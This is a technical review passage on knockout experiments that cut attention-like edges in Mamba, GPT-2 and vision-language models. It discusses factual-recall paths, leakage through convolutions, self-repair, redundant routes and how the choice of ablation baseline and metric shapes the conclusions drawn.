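Endy and colleagues cut single entries of Mamba's attention-like matrix, much as Geva and colleagues had cut attention edges in GPT-2, and tested both kinds of model on the same facts. Information can still pass through Mamba's convolution and skip term after these cuts, so some of their results are more trustworthy than others.

### The experiment

Endy and colleagues tested the original Mamba (which they call Mamba-1), Mamba-2, GPT-2 and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows the original Mamba design. The largest versions of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 have 2.8, 2.7 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they also tested two smaller versions of each. They then ran the experiment on three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models, which are newer transformers, to see whether GPT-2 is a typical transformer.

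The experiments used 672 facts from CounterFact that all the models completed correctly, so differences between the models can't come from differences in the prompts. These facts are probably easier than average, but testing each model on all the facts it completed correctly, whether or not the others did, barely changed the patterns.

In each run, they cut the last position's edges to the subject, the relation, the first token or itself in every channel of nine consecutive layers, then measured the relative change in the probability of the correct token. Mamba-2's usual code never forms the full matrix, so they rewrote the layer to compute it. They plot each result at the first layer of the window, whereas Geva and colleagues use the middle layer, so the same effect appears about four layers earlier in the Mamba curves.

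### The path from the subject

Cutting the last position's edges to the subject lowered the probability of the correct token in every model. The drop was largest when the edges were cut in what Endy and colleagues call the late-intermediate layers, roughly 70% of the way through the network. The Llama 3 and Mistral models showed the same drop.

This agrees well with what Sen Sharma and colleagues found by a different method. In a 64-layer Mamba, a nine-layer window that starts 70% of the way up covers about layers 45 to 53. Sen Sharma and colleagues saw their second drop for the subject when they centred a ten-layer window on layers 43 to 48, and their transplant experiment also pointed to a change around layer 46. They replaced the input to the convolution, which affects all later positions, while Endy and colleagues changed only what the last position reads. The two interventions have different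 side effects, so a side effect is unlikely to explain both drops.

The result also shows that the model needs some of the subject's information to reach the last position directly, at least in this range of layers, which Sen Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish. Endy and colleagues cut only the last position's edges, so the subject's information could still reach the words between the subject and the end of the prompt in the same layer.

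### Where the models differ

The other three cuts affected the models differently:

| Edges cut from the last position | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the subject | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers |
| To the relation | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise | Large drop in the earliest layers, which fades with depth |
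| To the first token | Little effect | Little effect | Clear drop |
| To itself | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect | Little effect |

The most surprising difference is when the models need the relation. GPT-2 needs access to it in the first layers, while the Mamba models seem to need it only near the end. Endy and colleagues attribute such differences to the architectures. However, early dependence on the relation may be particular to GPT-2, since it isn't among the features they list as common to all the transformers. Those features are the drop for the subject, the small effect of the last position's edge to itself and, in nearly all of them, a dependence on the first token.

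The late timing in Mamba also conflicts with Sen Sharma and colleagues' finding that replacing the non-subject tokens did the most harm in the early-to-middle layers. The convolution may explain the conflict. In "Beats Music is owned by", the words "owned" and "is" are only one and two positions before "by", so the convolution and the skip term still carry their information to "by" after the cut. Replacing the input to the convolution blocks this route.

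Mamba might therefore gather information about the relation early, as GPT-2 does, but through a path that the cut doesn't block. Replacing the input also disturbs every later position, so the early drop that Sen Sharma and colleagues found could have other causes. Prompts in which the relation words are more than three positions from the end would help decide between these explanations. If the convolution hides an early effect, cutting the relation edges in early layers should do more damage on such prompts.

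### Slow and fast channels

Endy and colleagues also asked which channels carry the subject's information to the last position. They calculated exp(A) for each number in a channel's state, added up the results and ranked the channels by the total. A high total means the channel's state fades slowly. They called the top third of channels "context-dependent" and the bottom third "context-independent", and put the middle third in neither group.

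They then cut the edges from the last position to the subject in only one of these groups. Cutting them in the slow third lowered the probability of the correct token almost as much as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fast third had little or no effect. This held for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, and the smaller versions of the first two. The two groups gave similar results for edges to the relation, the first token and the last token itself.

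Part of this follows from the formula for M. The weight on an earlier token contains the factor exp(A × S), where S is the sum of the step sizes in between. Suppose S is 2 between the subject and the last position. The factor is 0.82 in a slow channel with A = −0.1, and 0.018 in a fast channel with A = −2. The fast channel's edge is already almost zero, so cutting it can have little effect. The relation is usually closer to the end of these prompts, where S is smaller and the two kinds of channel differ less. This may be why the groups differed only for the subject.

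The result wasn't guaranteed, though, because S depends on the step sizes, which each channel computes from the tokens. If S is 20 in the slow channel and 0.5 in the fast one, the factors become 0.14 and 0.37, and the fast channel keeps more of the subject. So the experiment shows that the trained models don't use small step sizes to keep the subject in channels with a fast decay, and that the other two thirds of the channels can't compensate when the slow third loses access to the subject.

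Endy and colleagues describe this analysis as correlational. The cuts are interventions, so they do show that the slow channels matter. But slow channels may differ from fast ones in other ways, such as the size of their outputs, so decay might not be the reason they matter. A fairer comparison would use a third of the channels with equally large contributions but a different mix of decay rates.

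They also suggest that developers could safely prune the fast channels, but that doesn't follow from this experiment. A channel that contributes nothing to the path from the subject may still be important for combining neighbouring words or for grammar, which the experiment didn't measure.

### How the size of the window changes the result

Endy and colleagues repeated the main experiment with windows of 1, 3, 5, 9, 12 and 15 layers. Wider windows produced larger effects and smoother curves. The curves for narrow windows had short spikes, which suggests that some individual layers matter more than their neighbours. The largest drop for the subject stayed at about the same depth, so its location doesn't depend on the choice of nine layers.

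The size of the drop depends on the window size. Nine layers are 14% of a 64-layer Mamba, 19% of the 48-layer GPT-2 and 37.5% of the smallest Mamba, which has 24 layers. With nine-layer windows, the drop was much larger in the smallest models than in the larger ones, and the curves had a different shape. With narrower windows, the smallest models behaved more like the larger ones. Endy and colleagues therefore recommend smaller windows for smaller models. A three-layer window would cut about the same share of the smallest Mamba as a nine-layer window cuts of the largest.

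A Mamba layer has about half as many parameters as a transformer layer, so there is no obvious way to match windows of layers between the two architectures. It makes more sense to compare the depth at which each model is vulnerable than how far the probability of its answer falls.

The window tests also distinguish effects spread across many layers from effects that come from a single layer. In GPT-2, cutting the first token in one layer did almost nothing, and the damage grew as the window widened. We would expect this if many layers use the first token as an attention sink and each makes a small difference. The sharp rise in Mamba-1, by contrast, comes from one layer.

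### A cut that makes the model almost certain

When Endy and colleagues cut the last position's edge to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct token rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They traced the effect to the final layer. Falcon-Mamba also showed a marked rise, but Mamba-2 did not. Endy and colleagues call the result surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

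Endy and colleagues also plotted the probability before and after the cut for each prompt, and the rise was consistent. The average relative change alone would be a poor guide because it can't fall below −100% but has no upper limit. A rise from 0.05 to 0.99 counts as +1,880%, so a few prompts that start with a low probability could produce a large average.

The effect is also very large for one layer, since raising the correct token's probability from 0.3 to 0.99 multiplies its odds by about 230. The cut can't simply be promoting a fixed token, because the correct answer differs from prompt to prompt. Removing an edge also can't add knowledge about Beats Music, so the information that picks out "Apple" must already be at the last position or reach it through what remains of the final layer.

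The paper describes Mamba-1 as relying heavily on its last token. The drop in somewhat earlier layers fits that description, but in the final layer, cutting the edge raises the probability the model gives the right answer. Several explanations are possible, but nobody appears to have tested them.

#### The edge carries the last few words

The entry M(q,q) multiplies u(q). In "Beats Music is owned by", u(q) is a blend of "Music", "is", "owned" and "by", so cutting the edge removes some of the immediate context as well as the last token.

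The final layer might use this context to promote words that often follow a phrase like "is owned by", such as "the" or "a". These compete with "Apple" for probability, so removing the edge would help "Apple". The rise after cutting the relation edges fits this idea, because those edges also carry words from near the end of the prompt. (If the relation group in the experiment includes the last token, though, that cut removes the same edge and the rise tells us nothing new.)

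A researcher could test this by checking which tokens lose probability after the cut. If they are mostly common words like "the", that would support this explanation. A researcher could also recompute u(q) from the last token alone and remove only the part of the edge's contribution that comes from the three tokens before it.

#### The cut upsets a balance with the skip term

Pitorro and Treviso show that the diagonal entry M(q,q) and the skip term D multiply the same blend, u(q), so the position's total contribution to itself in a channel is (M(q,q) + D) × u(q). If M(q,q) and D have opposite signs, they partly cancel. For example, if M(q,q) is −0.9, D is 1 and u(q) is 4, the contribution is 0.4. The cut sets M(q,q) to zero, which makes the contribution 4, ten times as large.

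In this case, the rise would come from a large contribution that the model normally offsets, not from missing information. Comparing the two terms in the final layer would show how often they cancel. Cutting both would remove the blend from the SSM's output. If the probability no longer rises, the imbalance probably caused the earlier rise.

#### The model becomes more confident without knowing more

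The cut may also sharpen the whole distribution. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which it computes from scores called logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 keeps the tokens in the same order but changes their probabilities to 0.994, 0.006 and almost 0.

Endy and colleagues used only prompts that the models answer correctly, so the top token is always the right one. Sharpening would therefore look like better recall on every prompt. On a prompt where the right answer comes second, sharpening would reduce that answer's probability, in this example from 0.3 to 0.006. A simple test would be to make the same cut on facts that the model gets wrong.

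A plausible mechanism is the normalisation that language models apply to the final vector before they compute the logits. If the final layer adds something large that has little to do with the choice of token, normalisation shrinks everything else, and the model becomes less confident. Removing the addition makes the model more confident. GPT-2 has a few neurons that work in a similar way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that they change how spread out the predictions are, with little effect on which token is most likely. Removing them had no measurable effect on a version of GPT-2 without normalisation layers.

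Confidence and accuracy can also diverge in models with Mamba layers. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers that combine Mamba layers with attention. When they replaced the values of B, C and Δ in all the Mamba layers with fixed averages, the classifier became more confident but made more mistakes. They recommend tracking the rank of the correct answer as well as its probability, which would also help in knockout experiments, because rescaling the logits can't change the rank.

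Sharpening explains why the rise is so consistent, but it does not easily explain a large rise when the top two tokens start with similar probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, the logits would have to grow about 25-fold before the first token is 99 times as likely as the second. If normalisation were the only cause, removing the edge would have to shrink the final vector to about a twenty-fifth of its length. Removing one edge seems unlikely to have such a large effect, so sharpening may be only part of the explanation.

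Mamba-2 normalises each layer's output after the gate, which would limit any change in its size. This might explain why cutting the same edge in Mamba-2 has no such effect, whether the size changes because of the skip term or for another reason. But the two models also differ in other ways.

#### The code

The paper's formulas are inconsistent about this entry, so it would be sensible to check the public code first to see exactly what the cut removed. In the printed recurrence, the layer computes its output before the current token enters the state, which would make every diagonal entry zero. The printed formula for M puts a decay factor on the diagonal, where there should be none. These are probably slips in notation, because cutting an entry that is already zero would change nothing.

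Endy and colleagues suggest that developers might adjust Mamba's final layer to change its output distribution without losing factual accuracy. If the cut mainly sharpens predictions, the adjustment could worsen predictions on ordinary text, where several next words are often reasonable and a model that puts nearly all its probability on one of them will frequently be wrong.

### How much the leakage matters

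Sen Sharma and colleagues had warned that a cut of this kind lets information through, since their model could often still refer to the token. Endy and colleagues reply that their simple implementation reproduces the patterns known from transformers. (They attribute the difficulty to the convolution and a softmax, but the obstacle that Sen Sharma and colleagues describe after the convolution is the SiLU.)

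The reply is only partly convincing. The experiment is meant to find out whether Mamba moves facts in the same way as a transformer, so finding a similar pattern can't by itself prove that the method works. But the leak mostly makes a path harder to detect, because it gives the model another way to get the information. If the probability falls sharply despite the leak, the model must depend on something that the cut removed.

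Another reason the two groups' observations are compatible is that their cuts differed in size. Sen Sharma and colleagues removed one token's contribution, which leaves copies of it in the next three columns. Endy and colleagues cut all the subject's columns at once. In a five-token subject, the copies of the first two tokens fall entirely within the subject, so the cut removes them too. Only the last three tokens leave copies in the columns after the subject. The last token leaves the most copies there and is often the most important one, so the true dependence on the subject may be larger than the measured drop.

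A null result is much less reliable, because the model may not need the token or may still get its information through the convolution. This ambiguity matters most for the relation cuts in early layers, because the relation is usually close to the last position. It also applies to the small effects of cutting the first token in Mamba and the last token's edge to itself in Mamba-2, where the skip term carries the same blend of tokens from the convolution.

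Leakage can also obscure which token caused a drop. Some of the damage from cutting the relation edges may come from losing the copies of the subject in those columns. And if the convolution leaks more in some layers than in others, the largest drop could appear where the leak is smallest instead of where most information flows. This is unlikely for the subject, because the result agrees with that of Sen Sharma and colleagues, whose method doesn't leave copies in the neighbouring columns, but there is no such agreement for the relation.

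Endy and colleagues acknowledge that a cut puts the model in an unnatural state, which could itself change the prediction. They argue that the damage probably comes from missing information because it is confined to certain layers. The anomaly in Mamba-1 is a reason for caution about this argument. It is confined to a single layer, yet it is hard to see how missing information about the fact could make the model almost certain of the right answer. For cuts to the subject, there is better evidence of missing information than the narrow range of layers. The drop appears in every model. Cutting the first token also has little effect in the Mamba models, so losing an edge to the last position doesn't always disrupt them, although this is a smaller cut than removing a whole subject.

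### Large weights on the first token

Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token had little effect in any of the Mamba models, including Falcon-Mamba. They take this as a sign that attention sinks depend on normalised weights. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about Falcon-Mamba. In the model's hidden attention matrices, the weight on the first token grows with depth and dominates nearly all the others in the last layers.

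Nguyen and colleagues had predicted this from a mathematical model of Mamba. They treat depth as time and follow each token's vector through the layers. Normalisation fixes the length of the vectors, so only their direction changes. Under several simplifying assumptions, including the same decay and step size in every channel, they prove that from almost any starting point, later tokens move exponentially fast towards the first token's direction or its exact opposite. The model leaves out the convolution and the gate, so the result suggests what a real Mamba might do but doesn't prove it.

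They then tested Falcon-Mamba on 170 texts of 16 tokens, sampling 200 channels in each layer. For each channel, they averaged the weight on the first token across all positions and counted the channel as having a sink if the average was above 0.3. The share of channels with a sink rose with depth, and the first token scored higher than any other position.

This threshold comes from work on transformers, where a weight of 0.3 means 30% of the row, which isn't the case in Mamba. In the three-token example used earlier to derive the matrix, the average weight on "Beats" is 0.27, so "Beats" isn't a sink. Doubling C at every position would raise the average to 0.53 and make "Beats" a sink, even though the weights' relative sizes wouldn't change. Larger weights in later layers could therefore explain part of the rise with depth, but not why the first token scores higher than the others. The published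 maps also pass the weights through a softmax, which Mamba doesn't do, so a strongly negative weight looks like almost no weight.

Even if the large weights are real, they don't contradict the knockout results, because a large weight has little effect if it multiplies a small input or if the gate closes the channel. Cutting the first token in Mamba also leaves the other weights in the row unchanged, unlike masking a sink in a transformer. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, similarly found that boundary tokens in Mamba-2 have unusually large step sizes, but that perturbing those step sizes barely changes the model's predictions.

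The knockout experiment might also miss a real influence of the first token. The convolution copies the first token into the next three columns, which stay open after the cut. If the other tokens have also moved towards the first token's direction, as the theory predicts, the last position can get much the same information from them. In that case, the first token would shape the whole computation, but cutting its edges to the last position would change very little.

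The two studies also used different texts. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over all reading positions, while Endy and colleagues cut edges only from the last position. In Falcon-Mamba, the size of a weight may not match how much the model relies on it, but showing this would require both measurements on the same prompts. A researcher could record the last position's weights on the first token in the CounterFact prompts, find the layers and channels where they are largest, and cut the edges there.

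## Why a small effect does not show that a path is unused

Suppose a researcher cuts the edges from "by" to "Music" and the model still answers "Apple". This only shows that the model doesn't use those edges if the information can't reach "by" another way, no other part of the model compensates for the cut, the cut covers every layer in which "by" reads "Music", and the measure can detect a loss. Experiments on real models often fail to meet one of these conditions.

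When cutting a model off from an image doesn't lower its accuracy, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026, *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*) conclude only that this cut, at this position, didn't change overall accuracy on the examples they tested. Some answers may have improved while others got worse, and the information may have arrived by another route.

### Information that arrives through a relay

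In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied whether a prompt should put a question about an image before or after the image. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, does better with the question last. To find out why, the researchers used 250 yes/no items and cut the last position's edges to the question, the image, or a random stretch of text of the same size, in all 36 layers. The table shows how much accuracy changed.

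| Edges cut from the last position | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| To the question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| To the image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| To random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The model uses the image when it comes first, so the zeros don't show that the model ignores whichever input comes first, image or question. The items come from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that call for different answers. With the question last, the model gets 79% of the full benchmark right, which it couldn't do if it ignored the image.

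The effect can be small because the cut changes only the last position's row. When the question comes last, information from the image can still reach the last position through the question tokens. When the question comes first, information from it can reach the image tokens. In one example, Abhinandan and colleagues asked two different questions about the same image. The vectors at the image tokens were identical for both questions when the image came first, but differed when the question came first, with their cosine similarity falling to 0.825 in the last layer. The closing words of the prompt can also pass on information.

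Abhinandan and colleagues therefore claim that the last position reads the question directly in one order but not in the other, and the data fit that claim. They also claim that the position of the question controls what the answer is computed from, but this is too strong. When the question comes first, the image tokens carry some of it, so cutting them off may remove information about both the question and the image.

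The losses in the table are small in absolute terms but large compared with the uncut model's margin above chance. Guessing gets about half of the items right, and the uncut model scored only 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with it last, which is 0.076 and 0.088 above chance. The loss of 0.056 is nearly two thirds of the 0.088 margin, and the loss of 0.096 takes the model slightly below chance.

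The zeros are also less convincing because the model had so little to lose. The 95% interval for the 0.056 loss runs from 0.020 to 0.096. If the zeros are about as uncertain, the true loss in those cases could be almost 0.04, nearly half of what the model had to lose. On a sample where it did as well as it does on the full benchmark, the model would have had more than three times as much to lose.

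To detect information relayed through other positions, an experiment has to cut what those positions read as well as what the last position reads. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) did this in LLaVA-1.5-13b, with the image placed before the question and each cut covering a window of nine layers. Cutting the last position off from the image had little effect on most types of question. Cutting it off from the question lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 30%, and cutting the question off from the image in the lowest layers lowered it by about 60% on average. Information from the image evidently moves first to the question positions and then to the last position, and an experiment that cut only what the last position reads would have missed the first step.

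But a researcher has to know where the relays are, and they can be easy to overlook. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) reports that Chameleon-7B passes much of the image information through a single end-of-image marker. Cutting the text off from this marker reduced the score on a question-answering benchmark from 0.51 to 0.25, while cutting it off from the 32nd image token changed nothing. A researcher who divides a prompt into "image" and "question" might not put the marker in either group.

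Several weak relays can also work in parallel. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models assemble a word that has been split into several tokens. In longer words, each middle token passes on less, but corrupting all the middle tokens together has a larger effect. It lowers the measure of how well the last token represents the word by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. In Mamba, the convolution adds relays within a single layer.

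Information can also pass through text the model has already written. Osaka and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-32B reason in writing before it counted objects of a given colour. Cutting access to the image lowered accuracy if the model hadn't yet written down the colours it needed, but had no measurable effect after it had written them down.

The written text explained only part of the result. In another test, Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer and then blocked its access to the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% if image information had been able to reach the question tokens, and from 80% to 66% if it hadn't. The visible text was identical, so the vectors computed earlier must also have made a difference.

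Cutting relays also blocks whatever else they carry. When Abhinandan and colleagues widened the image cut to the whole span after the question, accuracy on question-first prompts fell by 0.204, to about 0.37. That is below chance, and a model that had only lost information should do no worse than guessing, so the wider cut must have disturbed the model in some other way. Abhinandan and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence.

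### Two paths that can each do the job

A relay may be the model's usual route, or it may matter only when the direct route is cut. In either case, detecting redundancy requires cutting both routes at once. The table adds this joint cut to the single cuts compared at the start. It covers a model that has two routes, A and B, and answers correctly before any cut.

| What the answer needs | Cut A | Cut B | Cut both |
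|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | wrong |
| B | right | wrong | wrong |
| Both A and B | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Either A or B | right | right | wrong |
| Neither | right | right | right |

The last two rows differ only when both paths are cut, so cutting one path at a time cannot distinguish two redundant paths from two useless ones.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, measured two such cases in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter in a particular shape. The model has to find the right panel and then read its letter. With no paths cut, it answered all 500 test items correctly.

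| What the model needs | Direct route cut | Route through the words in between cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location of the panel, from the word for the shape | 99.7% | 90.6% | 25.3% |
| The letter, from the image | 88.2% | 96.4% | 2.6% |

(For the letter, the direct cut covers only the 32 attention heads that normally fetch it.)

In the first row, the drops from the single cuts add up to 9.7 points, but the joint cut lowers accuracy by 74.7 points. Cutting the same positions off from the word before the shape left accuracy at 99.9%, so the size of the cut doesn't explain the large drop. A model with access to the letters but no information about which panel to use should be right about one time in four, which is very close to the 25.3% that remains after the joint cut. A model without access to the letters has to guess from the whole alphabet, which fits the 2.6%.

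A joint cut shows that the routes can replace each other, but not which of them the model normally uses. Transplanting states from another input is better suited to that question. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name objects in images, then replaced the states at the text tokens with states recorded for a different image. If the model normally got the object's identity from the text tokens, its answer should have followed the transplanted states. The answer followed the original image in all the synthetic examples and 96.7% of the natural ones.

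This suggests that the last position reads the object directly from the image. Yet cutting that direct path in every layer did not reduce accuracy on synthetic images, and it raised accuracy on natural ones by 1.4 points. The text tokens held enough information for the model to answer without that path. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise and transplanted text states from a run with the real image, the model named the object correctly in all the synthetic examples and 81.9% of the natural ones. They conclude that knockout shows what a model could do without a path, while transplants show what it normally does.

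The distinction is right, but the example isn't conclusive. Salazar and colleagues left special tokens out of both the cuts and the transplants. If a marker such as the one in Chameleon carries the object's identity to the last position, the answer would follow the original image and survive the direct cut without any rerouting. Repeating both experiments with the special tokens included would settle whether a marker explains the results.

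#### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation when they removed whole components instead of edges. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after ablating one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer compensated. This was surprising because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to keep backups.

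Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured the effect for individual heads, including those of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but a small, noticeable change in the logits remained.

Some of this compensation comes from reduced suppression rather than a second path. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name. Three "name mover" heads copy the name to the output, and two later heads make copied names less likely. When the researchers removed the name movers, the two later heads had less to suppress, and the resulting drop in suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation.

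*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer measurements for the same task. The model's logit for the right name is normally 2.57 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, although these heads normally do the copying. Eight backup heads make up for the loss, and removing them along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

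Joint cuts are hard to test exhaustively because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues avoid testing most of these combinations by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the known set in place and once without it, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect when the known set is missing. With 141 candidates, this takes fewer than 300 evaluations.

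This method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups don't respond to just any disturbance.

The same comparison should work for edges. Researchers would cut the direct path, then measure whether each possible relay matters more than before. But Gong and colleagues' method requires knowing the main set in advance. If researchers have already dismissed the main path because cutting it did nothing, they have no obvious path to cut first.

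### Reading that is spread over many layers

The source's vector stays in the residual stream, so if the path is cut in only a few layers, the last position can still read the source in the others. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and reading the source adds 0.5 to the gap between their logits in each of 12 layers, for a total gap of 6. The right answer then has a probability of 0.998. Cutting the path in any three-layer window reduces the gap to 4.5 and the probability to 0.989, a relative change of less than 1%, but cutting it in all 12 layers reduces the probability to 0.5.

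A path's effect can also look small when it is spread over many heads. The name cut in four middle layers of Laya had an effect of about 51 points, but when Khan and colleagues disabled single heads instead, the largest effect was 8.8 points. They had predicted that a few heads would account for most of the effect, but the top ten accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. A search for single heads with an effect of 10 points or more would have found none.

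The remedy is to widen the window until the effect stops growing, as Endy and colleagues did when they cut GPT-2's access to the first token. Because wide windows have drawbacks, a sweep with narrow windows and a single cut through all layers are more useful together than either is alone.

### Measures that cannot move

In the 12-layer example, each narrow cut removed a quarter of the evidence, but the probability hardly moved because it was already close to 1. Accuracy is even less sensitive. This is a particular concern for the synthetic tasks in Salazar and colleagues' study, where the model scored 100% before any cut, so cutting a path that contributes a great deal might not cause a single error.

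*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows how much an experiment can miss if it measures only accuracy. The study ablated 21 heads that push a model towards its prior knowledge and away from what the image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were ablated together didn't change when any one was ablated alone. But ablating a single head still lowered the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so each head did contribute.

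This also complicates the test for backup paths. If two paths each add 2 to a margin of 3, cutting either one leaves the answer right and cutting both makes it wrong, even though neither path compensates for the other. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from compensation. Gandikota and colleagues report accuracy for their joint cuts, so their results show that either route is enough, but not that one becomes more active when the other is gone. Gong and colleagues give stronger evidence of compensation because they measured the margin, and the damage from the joint cut still didn't equal the sum of the damage from the separate cuts.

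Log-probability is a common alternative to accuracy, and it can change even when the top answer doesn't. But it changes very little when the model is nearly certain. In the 12-layer example, cutting three layers lowers the log-probability by only 0.009, while the gap between the two logits falls from 6 to 4.5. The logit gap is therefore the better measure in such cases.

To measure the gap, the researcher has to choose a rival answer, and the result may depend on that choice. The gap can also shift by amounts too small to affect anything the model does. Using log-probability avoids the choice of a rival, but log-probability can fall because the model has become less confident in general, and large drops on a few prompts can dominate the average.

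Two reasonable measures of the same effect can disagree. In one test, Salazar and colleagues had a model identify whether a shape was at the top, bottom, left or right of an image. When they replaced the image with noise and transplanted the text states, accuracy was 100%, but the probability of the correct answer recovered only 8% of the way to normal. The accuracy score compared only the four permitted answers, and the correct one always ranked first among them. However, the model's preferred answer overall was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. The text states had preserved the information needed to choose between the four directions, but not the model's tendency to name one of them.

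## Why a large effect does not show what a path carries

If the model stops answering "Apple" after a researcher cuts the edge from "Music" to "by", the edge may carry information about Beats Music, but there are other possible explanations. The cut may have produced values that never occur in the model's ordinary use, the code may have removed something other than the intended edge, or any cut of that size might have had the same effect. Even if the model does depend on the edge, the wrong answer doesn't show what the edge contributes. Much of the best evidence on these problems comes from experiments that remove attention heads, neurons or whole layers, but the same reasoning applies to edges.

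### Values the model doesn't expect

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways in which replacing an internal value can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers use. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one, or receives a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only harm from deletion shows that the prediction depended on the information.

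How much spoofing an experiment causes depends on what replaces the original value. Suppose a component takes the value 9, 10 or 11 on three equally common prompts, and the harm from replacing it is the square of the change.

| Replacement | Value put in | Average harm | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100.67 | The loss of the component's usual level and of its variation between prompts |
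| Mean | 10 | 0.67 | The loss of the variation alone |
| Resample | 9, 10 or 11 at random | 1.33 | The loss of the variation, plus the harm from another prompt's value |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm, here 10 | 0.67 | The least harm possible without information about the prompt |

Replacing the value with zero does 150 times as much harm here as replacing it with the mean, although neither replacement contains any information about the prompt. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which trains a constant on the task to find the one that does the least harm. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm on average than the best constant. Resample ablation, for example, inserts a different constant each time, and none of those constants can do less harm on average than the best one.

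In this example the best constant is the mean, but that need not be true in real models. Li and Janson tested every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task described earlier. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. They attribute the extra harm from the other three methods to spoofing. If they are right, almost 90% of the harm from zero-ablating a typical component had nothing to do with lost information.

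Optimal ablation can also understate a component's role. Because the constant is fitted to one task, it can preserve any signal that all the task's prompts share, such as that the next word should be a name. A component that supplies only this signal would look useless, even if the model can't do the task without it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes neurons that seem to work this way. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Giving the selected neurons the values they had on other questions also barely changed the gap. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The 27%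 reduction therefore came from removing a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, rather than information about which city was the capital.

The choice between zeros and means doesn't always matter this much. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a school mathematics benchmark by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%. The two methods may not agree this closely in other cases, because they remove different things, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also points out.

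Setting M(q,k) to zero removes the usual level of whatever the edge carries. To keep that level, a researcher could leave the weight unchanged and replace value(k), or u(k) in Mamba, with its average over many prompts, only in the sum for position q. If the model answers wrongly after the cut to zero but correctly after the replacement, the edge probably supplies something that most prompts share. The sink-preserving cut that Zhou and colleagues used is another way to keep a model closer to its normal operation.

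### Code that removes something else

An experiment can also fail because the code doesn't do what its author intended. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes such an error in existing code for removing attention heads from GPT-2 small.

Each head produces its own block of numbers. The layer places these blocks side by side, then multiplies them by an output projection that mixes them. The faulty code set a block to zero after this projection, when blocks no longer corresponded to single heads. For example, if two heads output 3 and 1, a projection that computes their sum and difference gives 4 and 2. Correctly removing the first head, by setting its output to zero before the projection, gives 1 and −1. Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives 0 and 2, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

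Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The prompt lists four words and repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the faulty and correct code had no head in common among their five most important. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top fives did not overlap. The faulty version still produced a ranking with some large effects at the top, so its output alone would not have revealed the mistake.

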